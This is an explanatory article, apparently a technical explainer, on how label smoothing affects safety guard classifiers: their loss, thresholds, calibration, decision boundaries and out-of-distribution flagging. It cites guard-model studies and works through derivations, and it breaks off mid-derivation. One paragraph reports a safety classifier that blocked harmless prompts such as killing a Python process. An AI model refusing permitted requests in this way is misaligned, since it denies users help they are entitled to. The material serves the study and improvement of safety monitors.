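# Label smoothing in safe/unsafe classifiers: effects on the decision boundary, calibration and out-of-distribution flagging

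## Safe/unsafe classifiers, cross-entropy and label smoothing

A safe/unsafe classifier is a model that labels content as safe or unsafe. The content may be a prompt, a language model's response, or a file that could carry malware. A classifier that screens a language model's inputs or outputs is called a guard model. With label smoothing, developers train the classifier towards slightly softer targets, such as 0.95 for unsafe and 0.05 for safe, instead of 1 and 0. They hope this will produce less extreme scores and a more robust boundary between the classes. The method comes from image recognition with a thousand classes, and its effects there may not carry over to a safety problem with two.

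### From a prompt to a verdict

Suppose a user types "How do I get into a locked car?" A neural network first turns the words into features, a long list of numbers, and the classifier combines these into one raw number, the logit (z). The simplest design is the linear probe, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, fit to the internal activations of Anthropic's Claude models. There the logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The sigmoid function then converts the logit into a score between 0 and 1:

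s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. Developers read the score as the probability that the content is unsafe. The true risk (η) is the actual probability that an input with these features carries the label "unsafe". The system then compares the score with a threshold. If the locked-car prompt scores 0.88, the system classifies it as "unsafe" at a threshold of 0.5 and "safe" at a threshold of 0.9.

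Some guard models compute the score from a language model's token logits. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter classifier that takes a yes/no question about a piece of content, such as whether it promotes violence. Its score is e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)), where z_yes and z_no are the logits of the tokens "yes" and "no". This equals the sigmoid of z_yes − z_no, so the difference serves as z.

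The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score equals the threshold. These inputs have a logit of 0 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 2.2 at a threshold of 0.9. Moving the threshold trades missed harms (false negatives), where the classifier passes an unsafe input as safe, against false alarms (false positives), where it blocks a safe one. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents Polish-language classifiers, uses 0.5 by default and lets users change it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten public guard models on both errors and found that some passed nearly every harmless prompt but also most of the harmful ones. Overall accuracy can hide this imbalance because it depends on how many prompts of each class the test contains.

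### Cross-entropy with hard labels

Training needs a number that measures how wrong a score is. For two classes the usual choice is cross-entropy:

L = −[y ln s + (1 − y) ln(1 − s)]

Here y is the target. With hard labels, it is 1 for an unsafe example and 0 for a safe one. The loss for an unsafe prompt is 0.13 if it scores 0.88 and 2.12 if it scores 0.12. An optimiser adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average loss over the training set.

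The slope of this loss with respect to the logit is s − y. For an unsafe example with a hard label, the slope is s − 1, which is negative at every finite logit, so raising the logit always lowers the loss. The slope shrinks quickly as the logit grows, from about −0.007 at a logit of 5 to about −0.00005 at a logit of 10.

The consequences are clearest for separable data, where some boundary puts every unsafe training example on one side and every safe one on the other. If a linear classifier separates the data, doubling its weights doubles every logit, which lowers the loss on every example without changing any classification at a threshold of 0.5. No finite set of weights therefore minimizes the loss. As *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains, the loss stays above zero and can approach it only as the size of the weights tends to infinity.

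*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that, for linear classifiers, the direction of the weights converges even as their size diverges. The decision boundary therefore settles at the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training examples. The scores keep moving towards 0 and 1 after the boundary has nearly settled, so a score of 0.9999 may reflect long training more than strong evidence. This result holds for plain gradient descent. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam can lead to a different boundary, which matters here because *Bielik Guard*, for example, was trained with a variant of Adam.

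### Label smoothing and the value of ε

Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) to address two problems with hard labels, which no finite logit can match exactly. A network that learns to give full probability to every training label may overfit. Large gaps between logits, combined with a gradient that never exceeds 1 in size, also make the network slow to adapt. Label smoothing mixes the hard label with a uniform distribution over the K classes. With a mixing weight α, the correct class gets the target 1 − α + α/K and every other class gets α/K.

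They interpreted the formula as discarding the label with probability α and drawing a class at random to replace it. In their experiments on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, α was 0.1, so the correct class had a target of 0.9001 and each wrong class 0.0001. Label smoothing reduced the share of images for which the network's top prediction was wrong from 23.1% to 22.8%. This is a small gain in accuracy, and it does not measure robustness or calibration.

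With two classes, a random draw returns the correct label half the time. A mixing weight of 0.1 therefore gives targets of 0.95 and 0.05. The smoothing level (ε) is the target mass on the wrong class, here 0.05, and in general ε = α/2 for two classes. The loss for an unsafe example becomes

L = −[(1 − ε) ln s + ε ln(1 − s)]

and its slope becomes s − (1 − ε). At ε = 0.05 a score of 0.99 has a slope of +0.04, so a training step now lowers the logit, and the loss has its minimum at a finite value.

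Software libraries do not agree on what a setting of 0.1 means. PyTorch follows Szegedy and colleagues, as does Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, which gives the typical range of the setting as 0.0 to 0.1. Flux, a library for the Julia language, spells out the two-class formula as y(1 − α) + α/2, and TensorFlow likewise describes its option for two-class cross-entropy as squeezing the labels towards 0.5. By contrast, the function in RETURNN's *frontend.label_smoothing* takes the whole setting away from the correct class. MMPretrain, a library for image models, offers three formulas under one name. For two classes and a setting of 0.1 they work out as follows:

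| Library and mode | Target, unsafe example | Target, safe example | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, Hugging Face, Flux | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| MMPretrain, "original" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| MMPretrain, "classy_vision" | 0.955 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| MMPretrain, "multi_label" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| RETURNN | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Label smoothing needs even more care in guard models that answer with a token. *Shieldstral* uses cross-entropy over the full vocabulary, not over "yes" and "no" alone. If a developer applied label smoothing of 0.1 to such a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the uniform part would spread over all of them. For an unsafe example, "yes" would get a target of about 0.9 and "no" a target of one millionth. A safety score that compares only these two tokens would then have a target of about 0.999999, which is hardly smoother than a hard label.

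Ordinary label smoothing gives every unsafe example the same target, 1 − ε, and every safe example the same target, ε. Some other soft targets vary from one input to the next. *Bielik Guard* uses the percentage of annotators who marked a text. *DeepTrust* (2025), a study of Android malware detection, mixes the hard label with the score of a second classifier and calls this label smoothing too.

### Other methods called smoothing

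Randomized smoothing usually modifies a model's inputs. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025) describes SmoothLLM, a defence for language models that makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each and aggregates the model's responses. According to *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026), SmoothLLM exploits the fact that small changes can make a jailbreak prompt ineffective. The method runs when a prompt arrives and does not use the training labels.

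A variant that randomly changes labels is closer to label smoothing. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) describes a method that flips each training label with probability q, then uses a mathematical bound to limit how likely the resulting classifier is to change its prediction. For two classes, the average of the flipped labels equals a smoothed target with ε = q. However, the method is designed to provide a guarantee against an attacker who tampers with training labels, which label smoothing does not provide.

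Cunningham and colleagues use "logit smoothing" to mean averaging logits over neighbouring tokens. Their probe produces a logit at every token of a response, and in training they average these over a window of 16 tokens. If one token has a logit of 8 and the other fifteen have −3, the average is about −2.3, which gives a score of 0.09. The single token on its own would score above 0.999. Averaging suppresses isolated spikes and does not change the training targets.

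### Why developers expect it to help

Developers usually use label smoothing to reduce overconfidence. Hugging Face says its label smoothing setting is meant "to prevent overconfidence", and the documentation of Optax, a library of training tools, links smoothed labels to smaller logit gaps and better calibration. Outside safety, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that it made image classifiers and a translation model better calibrated.

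Developers also have reason to distrust their labels. A target of 0.95 is in effect a guess that one label in twenty is wrong, and the true figure may be higher in safety data. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), 27.5% of prompts received a different binary label when annotators labelled them again. But smoothing applies the same doubt to every label, so an explicit request for bomb-making instructions gets the same 0.95 target as a tasteless joke that half of all annotators would label safe.

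The argument that label smoothing makes the boundary less brittle involves more steps. As a rationale for its design, *DeepTrust* argues that hard labels enforce strict separation, which produces sharp boundaries, and that these boundaries are brittle when features are sparse and training data is scarce, which helps an attacker. One step is open to doubt, because shrinking every score towards 0.5 changes no verdict at a threshold of 0.5. To make the verdicts more robust, smoothing must also move the boundary or change the features it depends on. Each of these expectations is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

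### What "robust" can mean

Boundary robustness is the extent to which a classifier's verdict stays the same when its input changes, and it means little unless the kind of change is specified. An adversarial edit is a change that an attacker chooses to get a wrong verdict, such as adding a string of odd tokens to the end of a harmful request. The attacker can try thousands of edits and needs only one that works, so robustness to adversarial edits should be judged by the worst case.

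Paraphrasing can change a verdict without any attacker. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) calls a guard model semantically robust if every rewording that keeps the meaning also keeps the verdict. In its example, the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" received a safety score of 0.98, while the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" received 0.41. Higher scores mean safer, so the corresponding values of s are 0.02 and 0.59, on opposite sides of the 0.5 threshold. The paper's label flip rate is the share of original responses for which at least one paraphrase reverses the verdict.

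When the data source changes, all of the classifier's inputs change. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that most deployments rely on the assumption that future inputs will resemble the data used to calibrate the classifier. This assumption can fail badly. In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a competition entry, a safety classifier built on the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.834 on validation data but 0.448 on the competition's test set.

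Tolerance of wrong training labels is a different property, because the error enters before training and the inputs at deployment may be ordinary. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) measures it separately with a "noise slope", which must be small for a guard model to count as noise-robust. In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) place label smoothing among the methods for uncertain labels and adversarial training among those for shifts in the inputs. Adversarial training searches near each input for changes that raise the loss. Label smoothing alters the targets and shows the classifier no new inputs, so any protection against edited or unfamiliar prompts would have to be indirect.

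### Calibration, unfamiliar inputs and ranking

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80 of every 100 inputs scored 0.8 are unsafe. To measure miscalibration, expected calibration error (ECE) groups inputs into bins by the confidence of their verdicts, which is s for "unsafe" and 1 − s for "safe". ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. Suppose one bin has 800 inputs with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and another has 200 inputs with an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.55. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.15, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07.

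A classifier that is well calibrated on familiar data can become poorly calibrated when its inputs change. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) tested a logistic-regression safety classifier whose inputs were embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text from a language model. The experiment kept the classifier fixed and distorted the embeddings step by step to imitate updates to the language model. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 1.2% to 22.6%, and verdicts given with 90% confidence were right only 56% of the time.

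An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is of a kind, or from a source, that the training data did not cover. If none of 50,000 training prompts is in Polish, a Polish prompt is OOD. A simple detector flags any input for which the classifier's confidence is below, say, 0.7. It would catch a Polish prompt scored 0.55 and miss one scored 0.99. An unfamiliar input is not necessarily unsafe, and tests can confuse the two. The shift-detection study acknowledges that its shifted data are mostly harmful prompts and its reference data mostly harmless ones, so an alarm may respond to the change in class as well as the change in wording.

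Selective classification lets the classifier abstain on its least confident cases or pass them to a reviewer. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 inputs, 70 of them on the 200 inputs where it is least confident. If a reviewer takes those 200, the classifier makes 30 errors on the other 800, and its error rate falls from 10% to 3.75%. Cunningham and colleagues pass cases to a larger classifier when the unsafe score is high, rather than when confidence is low.

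AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance level. If two unsafe prompts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two safe ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the unsafe prompt ranks higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every logit, which is temperature scaling with a temperature of 2, turns a score of 0.98 into 0.875 and may correct overconfidence, but it doesn't change the AUROC or the order in which cases would go to a reviewer.

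## Theory: what score a smoothed classifier learns

Label smoothing changes which score minimises the training loss. For an idealised classifier, with unlimited training data and enough flexibility to give any input any score, simple algebra gives both the exact new score and the new meaning of every threshold.

### The loss and the target logit

The slope of the smoothed loss, −[(1 − ε) ln s + ε ln(1 − s)] for an unsafe example, follows from the chain rule, since the score s changes with the logit z at the rate s(1 − s):

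dL/dz = −(1 − ε)(1 − s) + εs = s − (1 − ε)

For a safe example the slope is s − ε. Both are the score minus the target, a pattern that holds for any soft target and any number of classes, as a lemma in *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D(x)) Alternative* (2017) proves. The slope for an unsafe example is zero when s = 1 − ε, which happens at the logit

z* = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

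With smoothing ε, the target logit is ln((1 − ε)/ε) for an unsafe example and the negative of that for a safe one. At ε = 0.05 the targets are 2.94 and −2.94. The unsafe target is 4.60 at ε = 0.01 and 2.20 at ε = 0.10. *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification* (Yamasaki and Tanaka, 2023) derives the general version for K classes, ln(K/α + 1 − K), which reduces to the same formula when K = 2 and α = 2ε.

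The loss for an unsafe example also has a simpler form:

L = ln(1 + e^(−z)) + εz

The first term is the hard-label loss, and the second adds a penalty of ε per unit of logit. An unsafe example at z = 6 has a score of 0.9975. With hard labels, the slope of its loss is −0.0025, so training still pushes the logit up weakly. With ε = 0.05, the slope is +0.0475, so training pushes the logit down about 19 times as strongly. The example's smoothed loss is 0.30, the same as that of an unsafe example with a score of only 0.79. The minimum is 0.20, at z = 2.94.

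*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) describes how a penalty such as label smoothing makes a linear classifier's logits cluster around a finite target across the training set, instead of growing without limit. The logits all depend on the same weights, so the classifier usually can't put every example exactly on the target. Training instead makes the cluster as tight as those weights allow, which can also rotate the decision boundary.

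*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to generative models, says label smoothing works well partly because it never encourages the wrong class on a training example, whereas strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) often does. For a single example, this follows from the formula, since z* is positive whenever ε is below 0.5. The guarantee is weaker when examples share weights, because a training step that pulls one unsafe example back from z = 6 may also push another from z = 0.2 to the wrong side of zero.

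### A safety classifier trained with hard labels

Logits can grow far beyond 2.94 when the labels are hard. *Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) inserted a safety classifier into the middle of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and trained it for ten passes over 18,000 safe and 18,000 unsafe prompts. The safety output was trained with ordinary cross-entropy on labels of exactly 0 and 1. A second loss term pushes the module's other outputs towards a probability of one half but does not apply to the safety logit.

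On held-out prompts, the mean logit was 17.01 for safe prompts and −14.33 for unsafe ones. Feng and colleagues treat safe as the positive class, so the signs flip if unsafe is positive. If read as a probability, the mean logit for unsafe prompts implies a chance of about 6 in 10 million that the prompt is safe, which is smaller than a training set of 36,000 prompts can support.

The classifier also made many errors on XSTest, a benchmark whose 250 safe prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones. The model answered only about 32% of them and refused, for example, "How can I kill a Python process?" When the researchers overrode the classifier and marked every prompt as safe, the model answered 95.2%, so the classifier's errors caused most of the refusals. The mean logits come from the held-out prompts, so they do not measure how extreme the scores were on XSTest.

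With smoothing at ε = 0.05, the loss for an unsafe training prompt with a logit of 14.33 would have a slope of +0.05, so training would lower the logit towards 2.94. The scores would become less extreme, but the Python prompt might still be on the wrong side of the boundary.

### From true risk to score

Prompts that look alike to a classifier can have different labels. Suppose 100 prompts have identical features and 30 of them carry the label "unsafe", so that the true risk is 0.3. At ε = 0.05 the training set contains 30 targets of 0.95 and 70 targets of 0.05 for these prompts, but the classifier has to give all of them the same score. The average slope is zero when the score equals the average target, 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32. For any true risk η, the ideal score is

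s = (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η) = (1 − 2ε)η + ε

Solving for the true risk gives the inverse:

η = (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

The ideal score therefore runs from ε to 1 − ε. A true risk of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5 at every smoothing level, so smoothing doesn't move the ideal boundary at that threshold. Yamasaki and Tanaka prove that, under the same ideal conditions, a smoothed classifier with a threshold of 0.5 still has the lowest possible error rate. Smoothing can move the boundary when data is limited or the model is restricted.

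Smoothing changes the true risk that every other threshold corresponds to. At ε = 0.05, a prompt with a true risk of 2% scores 0.068, and one that is certainly unsafe scores 0.95. The table gives the true risk at which the ideal score reaches each threshold.

| Threshold | Hard labels | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 1.0% | every input is above it | every input is above it |
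| 0.10 | 10% | 9.2% | 5.6% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 90.8% | 94.4% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 100% | never reached | never reached |

Suppose a platform sends every prompt with a risk of at least 2% to a human reviewer. After retraining with ε = 0.05, the platform would have to raise its threshold from 0.02 to 0.068, because at 0.02 every prompt would go to review. A system that blocks automatically at 0.99 would never block anything after the same retraining.

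A developer who knows ε can convert the thresholds, and the conversion preserves the ranking of inputs because the ideal score always rises with the true risk. But small logit errors matter more than they do with hard labels. With hard labels, true risks of 2% and 0.01% correspond to ideal logits of −3.89 and −9.21, a gap of 5.3. At ε = 0.05, the logits are −2.62 and −2.94, a gap of about 0.32. A downward error of that size would turn an estimated risk of 2% into 0.01% after conversion, while with hard labels it would turn 2% into about 1.5%. The problem is most serious for guard models, which may receive mostly harmless traffic and must distinguish small risks from tiny ones.

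A trained network can also give scores outside the ideal range. Yamasaki and Tanaka trained ResNet-18, an image network, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with a mixing weight α of 0.2. When they applied the inverse formula to its outputs, 81% of test images had at least one class probability below 0 or above 1. The excess was small, 0.0026 on the paper's measure of average size. A safety system that uses the inverse formula would have to clip such values to 0 or 1. If the system instead applied a blocking threshold of 0.99 to the uncorrected scores, it would block only inputs whose scores exceeded the ideal maximum.

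### The equivalence with random label flips

Li, Dasarathy and Berisha (2020) point out in *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* that label smoothing is equivalent, in expectation, to replacing each label with a wrong one at a fixed probability. For two classes, that probability is ε. Random flips give the same average targets as smoothing, and cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the average loss over the flips equals the smoothed loss.

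Smoothing and random label flips still differ within a single training run. At a score of 0.95 and ε = 0.05, smoothing gives an unsafe example a slope of zero. With random flips, the slope is −0.05 in 95% of draws and +0.95 in the other 5%. These slopes average to zero, but they make individual training steps noisy. If the developer flips the labels once and keeps them, a large network can also memorise the wrong labels, and its scores may be far from the optimum under smoothing.

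The equivalence also means smoothing does not correct label errors. If 10% of the labels in each class are already wrong, smoothing at ε = 0.05 raises the effective flip rate to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14%, so the ideal score of a prompt that is certainly unsafe falls from 0.90 to 0.86.

Correcting for known label error rates moves the targets in the opposite direction from smoothing. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues) constructs a loss whose average over the noisy labels equals the original loss on the correct ones. With cross-entropy and 10% errors in both classes, the formula is equivalent to using targets of 1.125 and −0.125, which are outside the range 0 to 1. Smoothing may still help with real label errors by making a network less likely to memorise them, but that would be an effect on training, since smoothing only makes the ideal score worse.

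Li and colleagues use the equivalence to calculate how much smoothing distorts the data, measured by the change in the Bayes error rate, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier. If this rate is R, two-class smoothing changes it by ε(1 − 2R). At ε = 0.05, the change is 0.048 when the best classifier errs 2% of the time and 0.01 when it errs 40% of the time. Uniform smoothing therefore distorts clear-cut cases, such as explicit requests for bomb-making instructions, more than disputed ones.

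The ideal smoothed classifier is underconfident by the same amount. If its verdicts are right 98% of the time in some region, its confidence there is 0.932, which is 0.048 too low. The classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) can be as high as ε. So smoothing can improve calibration only where hard-label training gives miscalibrated scores, as it often does with large networks.

To reduce the distortion, Li and colleagues propose structural label smoothing, which groups the training data into clusters, estimates the Bayes error rate of each and smooths the labels more where the classes overlap. The boundary at 0.5 stays in place as long as the flip probability ε is below 0.5 in every cluster. But the same score can correspond to different true risks in different clusters, which can reverse the ranking. An input with a true risk of 0.9 in a cluster with ε = 0.2 has an ideal score of 0.74,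 while one with a true risk of 0.8 in a cluster with ε = 0.02 has an ideal score of 0.788. A reviewer who starts with the highest scores would therefore see the less risky input first.

### Unequal smoothing of the two classes

Developers can also smooth the two classes by different amounts. Let the target be 1 − a for unsafe examples and b for safe ones. The ideal score becomes

s = (1 − a)η + b(1 − η) = b + (1 − a − b)η

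and it reaches 0.5 at a true risk of

η = (0.5 − b)/(1 − a − b)

If a and b are equal, the boundary stays at 0.5. If the developer smooths only the safe labels, with a = 0 and b = 0.1, the boundary moves to 0.4/0.9 = 0.444, and the classifier flags some inputs that are more likely safe than unsafe. If the developer smooths only the unsafe labels, with a = 0.1 and b = 0, the boundary moves to 0.556, and the classifier passes some inputs that are more likely unsafe than safe.

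Natarajan and colleagues derive the same formula for labels that are wrong at different rates in the two classes, with a as the error rate among unsafe examples and b as the rate among safe ones. Their correction also applies to unequal smoothing, where a threshold of (1 − a + b)/2 restores the original boundary. For a = 0 and b = 0.1, this threshold is 0.55. In that example, developers can instead keep the threshold at 0.5 and weight the loss by 0.45 on unsafe labels and 0.55 on safe ones.

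One-sided smoothing is common in generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator network produces artificial samples, such as images, and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. The generator trains on the discriminator's output. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, give the ideal discriminator for a target of α on real samples and β on generated ones:

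D(x) = (α p_data(x) + β p_model(x)) / (p_data(x) + p_model(x))

Here p_data and p_model are the densities of real and generated samples. If there are equal numbers of each, this is the formula for unequal smoothing, where real samples are the positive class, α = 1 − a and β = b. Because of the β term, D stays near β instead of falling to 0 where generated samples are common and real ones almost absent, so training does not push poor samples closer to the real data. Salimans and colleagues therefore smooth only the labels of real samples.

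This reason does not apply to a safety classifier, which has no generator to train. Even within GANs, it depends on the generator's loss. *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D(x)) Alternative* argues that the problem arises when the generator minimises log(1 − D) and disappears when it minimises −log D.

With β = 0, the ideal discriminator is the original one multiplied by a constant. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) counts this as an advantage because the function keeps its shape. *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) recommends one-sided smoothing for other two-class neural classifiers that give overconfident scores, but at a fixed threshold such as 0.5, the constant also moves the decision boundary.

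Which way the boundary moves depends on which class counts as positive. If unsafe is positive, smoothing only the positive labels by 0.1 puts the boundary at a true risk of 0.556, which makes the classifier more permissive. If safe is positive, as in the classifier by Feng and colleagues, the same smoothing puts the boundary at 0.444 and makes the classifier stricter.

### Platt's smoothed targets

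An older form of smoothing becomes weaker as the data grows. Platt (1999) wanted probabilities from support vector machines, classifiers whose raw output is an unbounded number. He trained the machine first and then fitted a sigmoid with two parameters to its outputs. For this second step he replaced the labels 1 and 0 with softer targets, which *Balancing Predictive Relevance of Ligand Biochemical Activities* (2021), a paper on predicting the activity of molecules, gives as

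t₊ = (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and t₋ = 1/(N₋ + 2)

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples used to fit the sigmoid. The purpose was to prevent overfitting. According to *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018), the targets follow from Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the labels of new data. Put simply, even after 20 positive examples out of 20, it would be rash to rule out a negative one, and the rule gives a probability of 21/22.

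Suppose a developer fits the sigmoid on 20 unsafe and 2,000 safe prompts. The targets are 0.955 for unsafe prompts and 0.0005 for safe ones, so a = 0.045 and b = 0.0005. By the formula for unequal smoothing, the ideal boundary moves to a true risk of about 52%. With 10,000 prompts in each class, the targets are 0.9999 and 0.0001, and the boundary stays at 50%.

Ordinary label smoothing keeps ε fixed regardless of dataset size. At ε = 0.05, the ideal score for a certainly unsafe prompt is 0.95 whether the classifier trains on a thousand examples or a billion. Platt's targets also apply only to the sigmoid he fitted after training the classifier, so they don't change its features or weights.

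### A modified loss that recovers the true risk

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the data grows. A smoothed classifier's score is an inconsistent estimate of the true risk η, because it converges to (1 − 2ε)η + ε. Yamasaki and Tanaka point out that inverting this formula gives a consistent estimate, but one that can fall below 0 or above 1.

They propose a modified loss that smooths the prediction as well as the target. For an unsafe example it is

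L = −[(1 − ε) ln((1 − 2ε)s + ε) + ε ln((1 − 2ε)(1 − s) + ε)]

The smoothed prediction now has to match the smoothed target, which it does on average when s = η. The score again directly estimates the true risk, and thresholds keep their original meaning. The best logit for an example that is certainly unsafe is again infinite.

The modified loss also limits the influence of extreme errors. Suppose a harmless prompt is mislabeled "unsafe" and the classifier gives it a score of 0.01. The slope is −0.99 with hard labels and −0.94 with ordinary smoothing at ε = 0.05, so the wrong label has a strong effect on the weights in both cases. With the modified loss, the slope is −0.14. As the score approaches 0, the modified loss levels off at about 2.85, while the other two losses grow without limit.

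This protection requires more data. Yamasaki and Tanaka compare the modified loss with ordinary logistic regression when the model is correctly specified, meaning that the true relation between features and risk has the form the model assumes. In one example with a single feature and ε = 0.1, the modified loss had a relative efficiency of 0.98 when the risk depended weakly on the feature (a coefficient of 1) and 0.78 when it depended strongly (a coefficient of 4). An efficiency of 0.78 means that the modified loss needs about 28% more data to estimate the coefficients equally well. Efficiency fell further as ε increased. In simulations with 25 to 800 training examples, stronger smoothing also led to worse estimates and more classification errors.

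The advantage appears when the model is misspecified. In a second simulation, Yamasaki and Tanaka replaced 5% of the data with copies of a single point, all with the same label. When that label was very unlikely under the true model, larger values of ε tended to give better coefficients and fewer errors. The support for robustness is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it comes from a model with two coefficients, one kind of contamination and a single run for each setting. It also applies to the modified loss, and ordinary smoothing has no comparable limit on the influence of a badly mislabelled example.

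The CIFAR-10 experiment compares the two forms of smoothing. Each number is the average test error over 20 runs. With ten classes, α is the mixing weight, and ε = α/2 does not apply.

| Mixing weight α | Ordinary smoothing | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.81% | 6.97% |
| 0.4 | 7.68% | 6.70% |
| 0.6 | 8.30% | 6.89% |
| 0.8 | 9.52% | 7.36% |

Hard labels gave an error of 7.84%, so ordinary smoothing made almost no difference at low values of α and increased the error at high ones. The modified loss gave a lower error than ordinary smoothing at every value of α. Yamasaki and Tanaka conclude that keeping the logits small does not explain the benefits of label smoothing and may reduce them. The evidence comes from only one dataset of small photographs, and they chose the best training epoch by its result on the test set, which makes all the error rates somewhat lower than they would be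 on new images. A two-class safety classifier could behave differently, since it has only one wrong class to receive the smoothed probability and its developers often care about thresholds far from 0.5.

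## Theory: where the decision boundary ends up

Shrinking every logit by the same factor does not change any classification at a threshold of 0.5, so label smoothing can make a linear classifier more robust only by moving its decision boundary. Recent theory describes when this happens.

### Distance to the boundary

If a linear classifier's logit is z = w·x + b, with features x, weights w and a constant b, the shortest distance from an input to the boundary at 0.5 is

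distance = |z| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose w = (6, 8), which has length 10, and a prompt has a logit of 5. Its score is 0.993 and its distance is 0.5. If smoothing halves w and b, the logit falls to 2.5 and the score to 0.92. The length of w also falls by half, so the distance is still 0.5, and an attacker needs the same change in the features to reverse the verdict.

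At thresholds other than 0.5, halving the logits moves the boundary, but a developer could get the same boundary with hard labels by changing the threshold, for example from 0.9 to 0.988. Apart from this threshold effect, smoothing changes a linear classifier's robustness only if it rotates w or shifts the boundary's offset, b/‖w‖.

Scores and verdicts can also change independently in trained networks, so a lower loss is weak evidence of a better boundary. In an experiment with hard labels on CIFAR-10, *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* reports that the validation loss rose from 0.52 after 50 epochs to 1.18 after 4,000, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The boundary improved, but the growing weights increased the loss on the remaining errors. *An Investigation of How Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (Chen, Ziyin and colleagues, 2020) reports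 that, in networks trained on handwritten digits with some labels deliberately corrupted, the smoothing level with the lowest test loss was not the one with the highest test accuracy.

### Maximum margin and logit clustering

With hard labels and separable data, plain gradient descent moves towards the maximum-margin boundary because each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−z), where z is its logit in the correct direction. As the logits grow, the boundary's direction comes to depend almost entirely on the examples nearest to it.

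For almost every dataset, the gap between the current direction and the maximum-margin one shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of training steps, while the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the gap. A classifier trained for a practical length of time may still be some way from the maximum margin.

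With label smoothing, examples far from the boundary keep influencing the weights, because training pulls them back towards their finite target logit. If we reverse the sign of every safe example's logit, a positive value always means a correct verdict. Training simultaneously chooses a direction for w that makes these logits cluster tightly relative to their mean and a length that puts the cluster near the target, but only the direction affects the boundary.

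This complicates the argument that smoothing makes the boundary sturdier. If smoothing leads away from the maximum-margin boundary, the nearest training example must be closer to the boundary than it would eventually be with hard labels, although the average distance may be longer. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* also notes that standard bounds guarantee good generalization for classifiers with a large margin. Smoothing can still generalize better where the largest margin on the training set depends on accidental patterns.

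*Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) points out that training data are linearly separable with high probability when features far outnumber examples. In high dimensions, even random labels are usually separable if the number of features is more than half the number of examples. A linear probe with 4,000 features could therefore fit almost any labelling of slightly fewer than 8,000 prompts.

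### From clustering to Fisher's linear discriminant

Beck and colleagues prove which direction gives the tightest cluster when the features are Gaussian. Suppose the two classes have means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. After the sign reversal, the logits are normally distributed with mean m = w·μ and standard deviation σ = √(wᵀΣw), so the expected loss depends only on m and σ.

For a fixed mean, a wider spread raises the expected loss. The loss curve is convex, which means that moving two logits apart by equal amounts costs at least as much on one side as it saves on the other. Doubling w doubles both m and σ, so every direction has its own fixed ratio σ/m. The best direction is the one with the smallest ratio, which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows to be

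w ∝ Σ⁻¹μ

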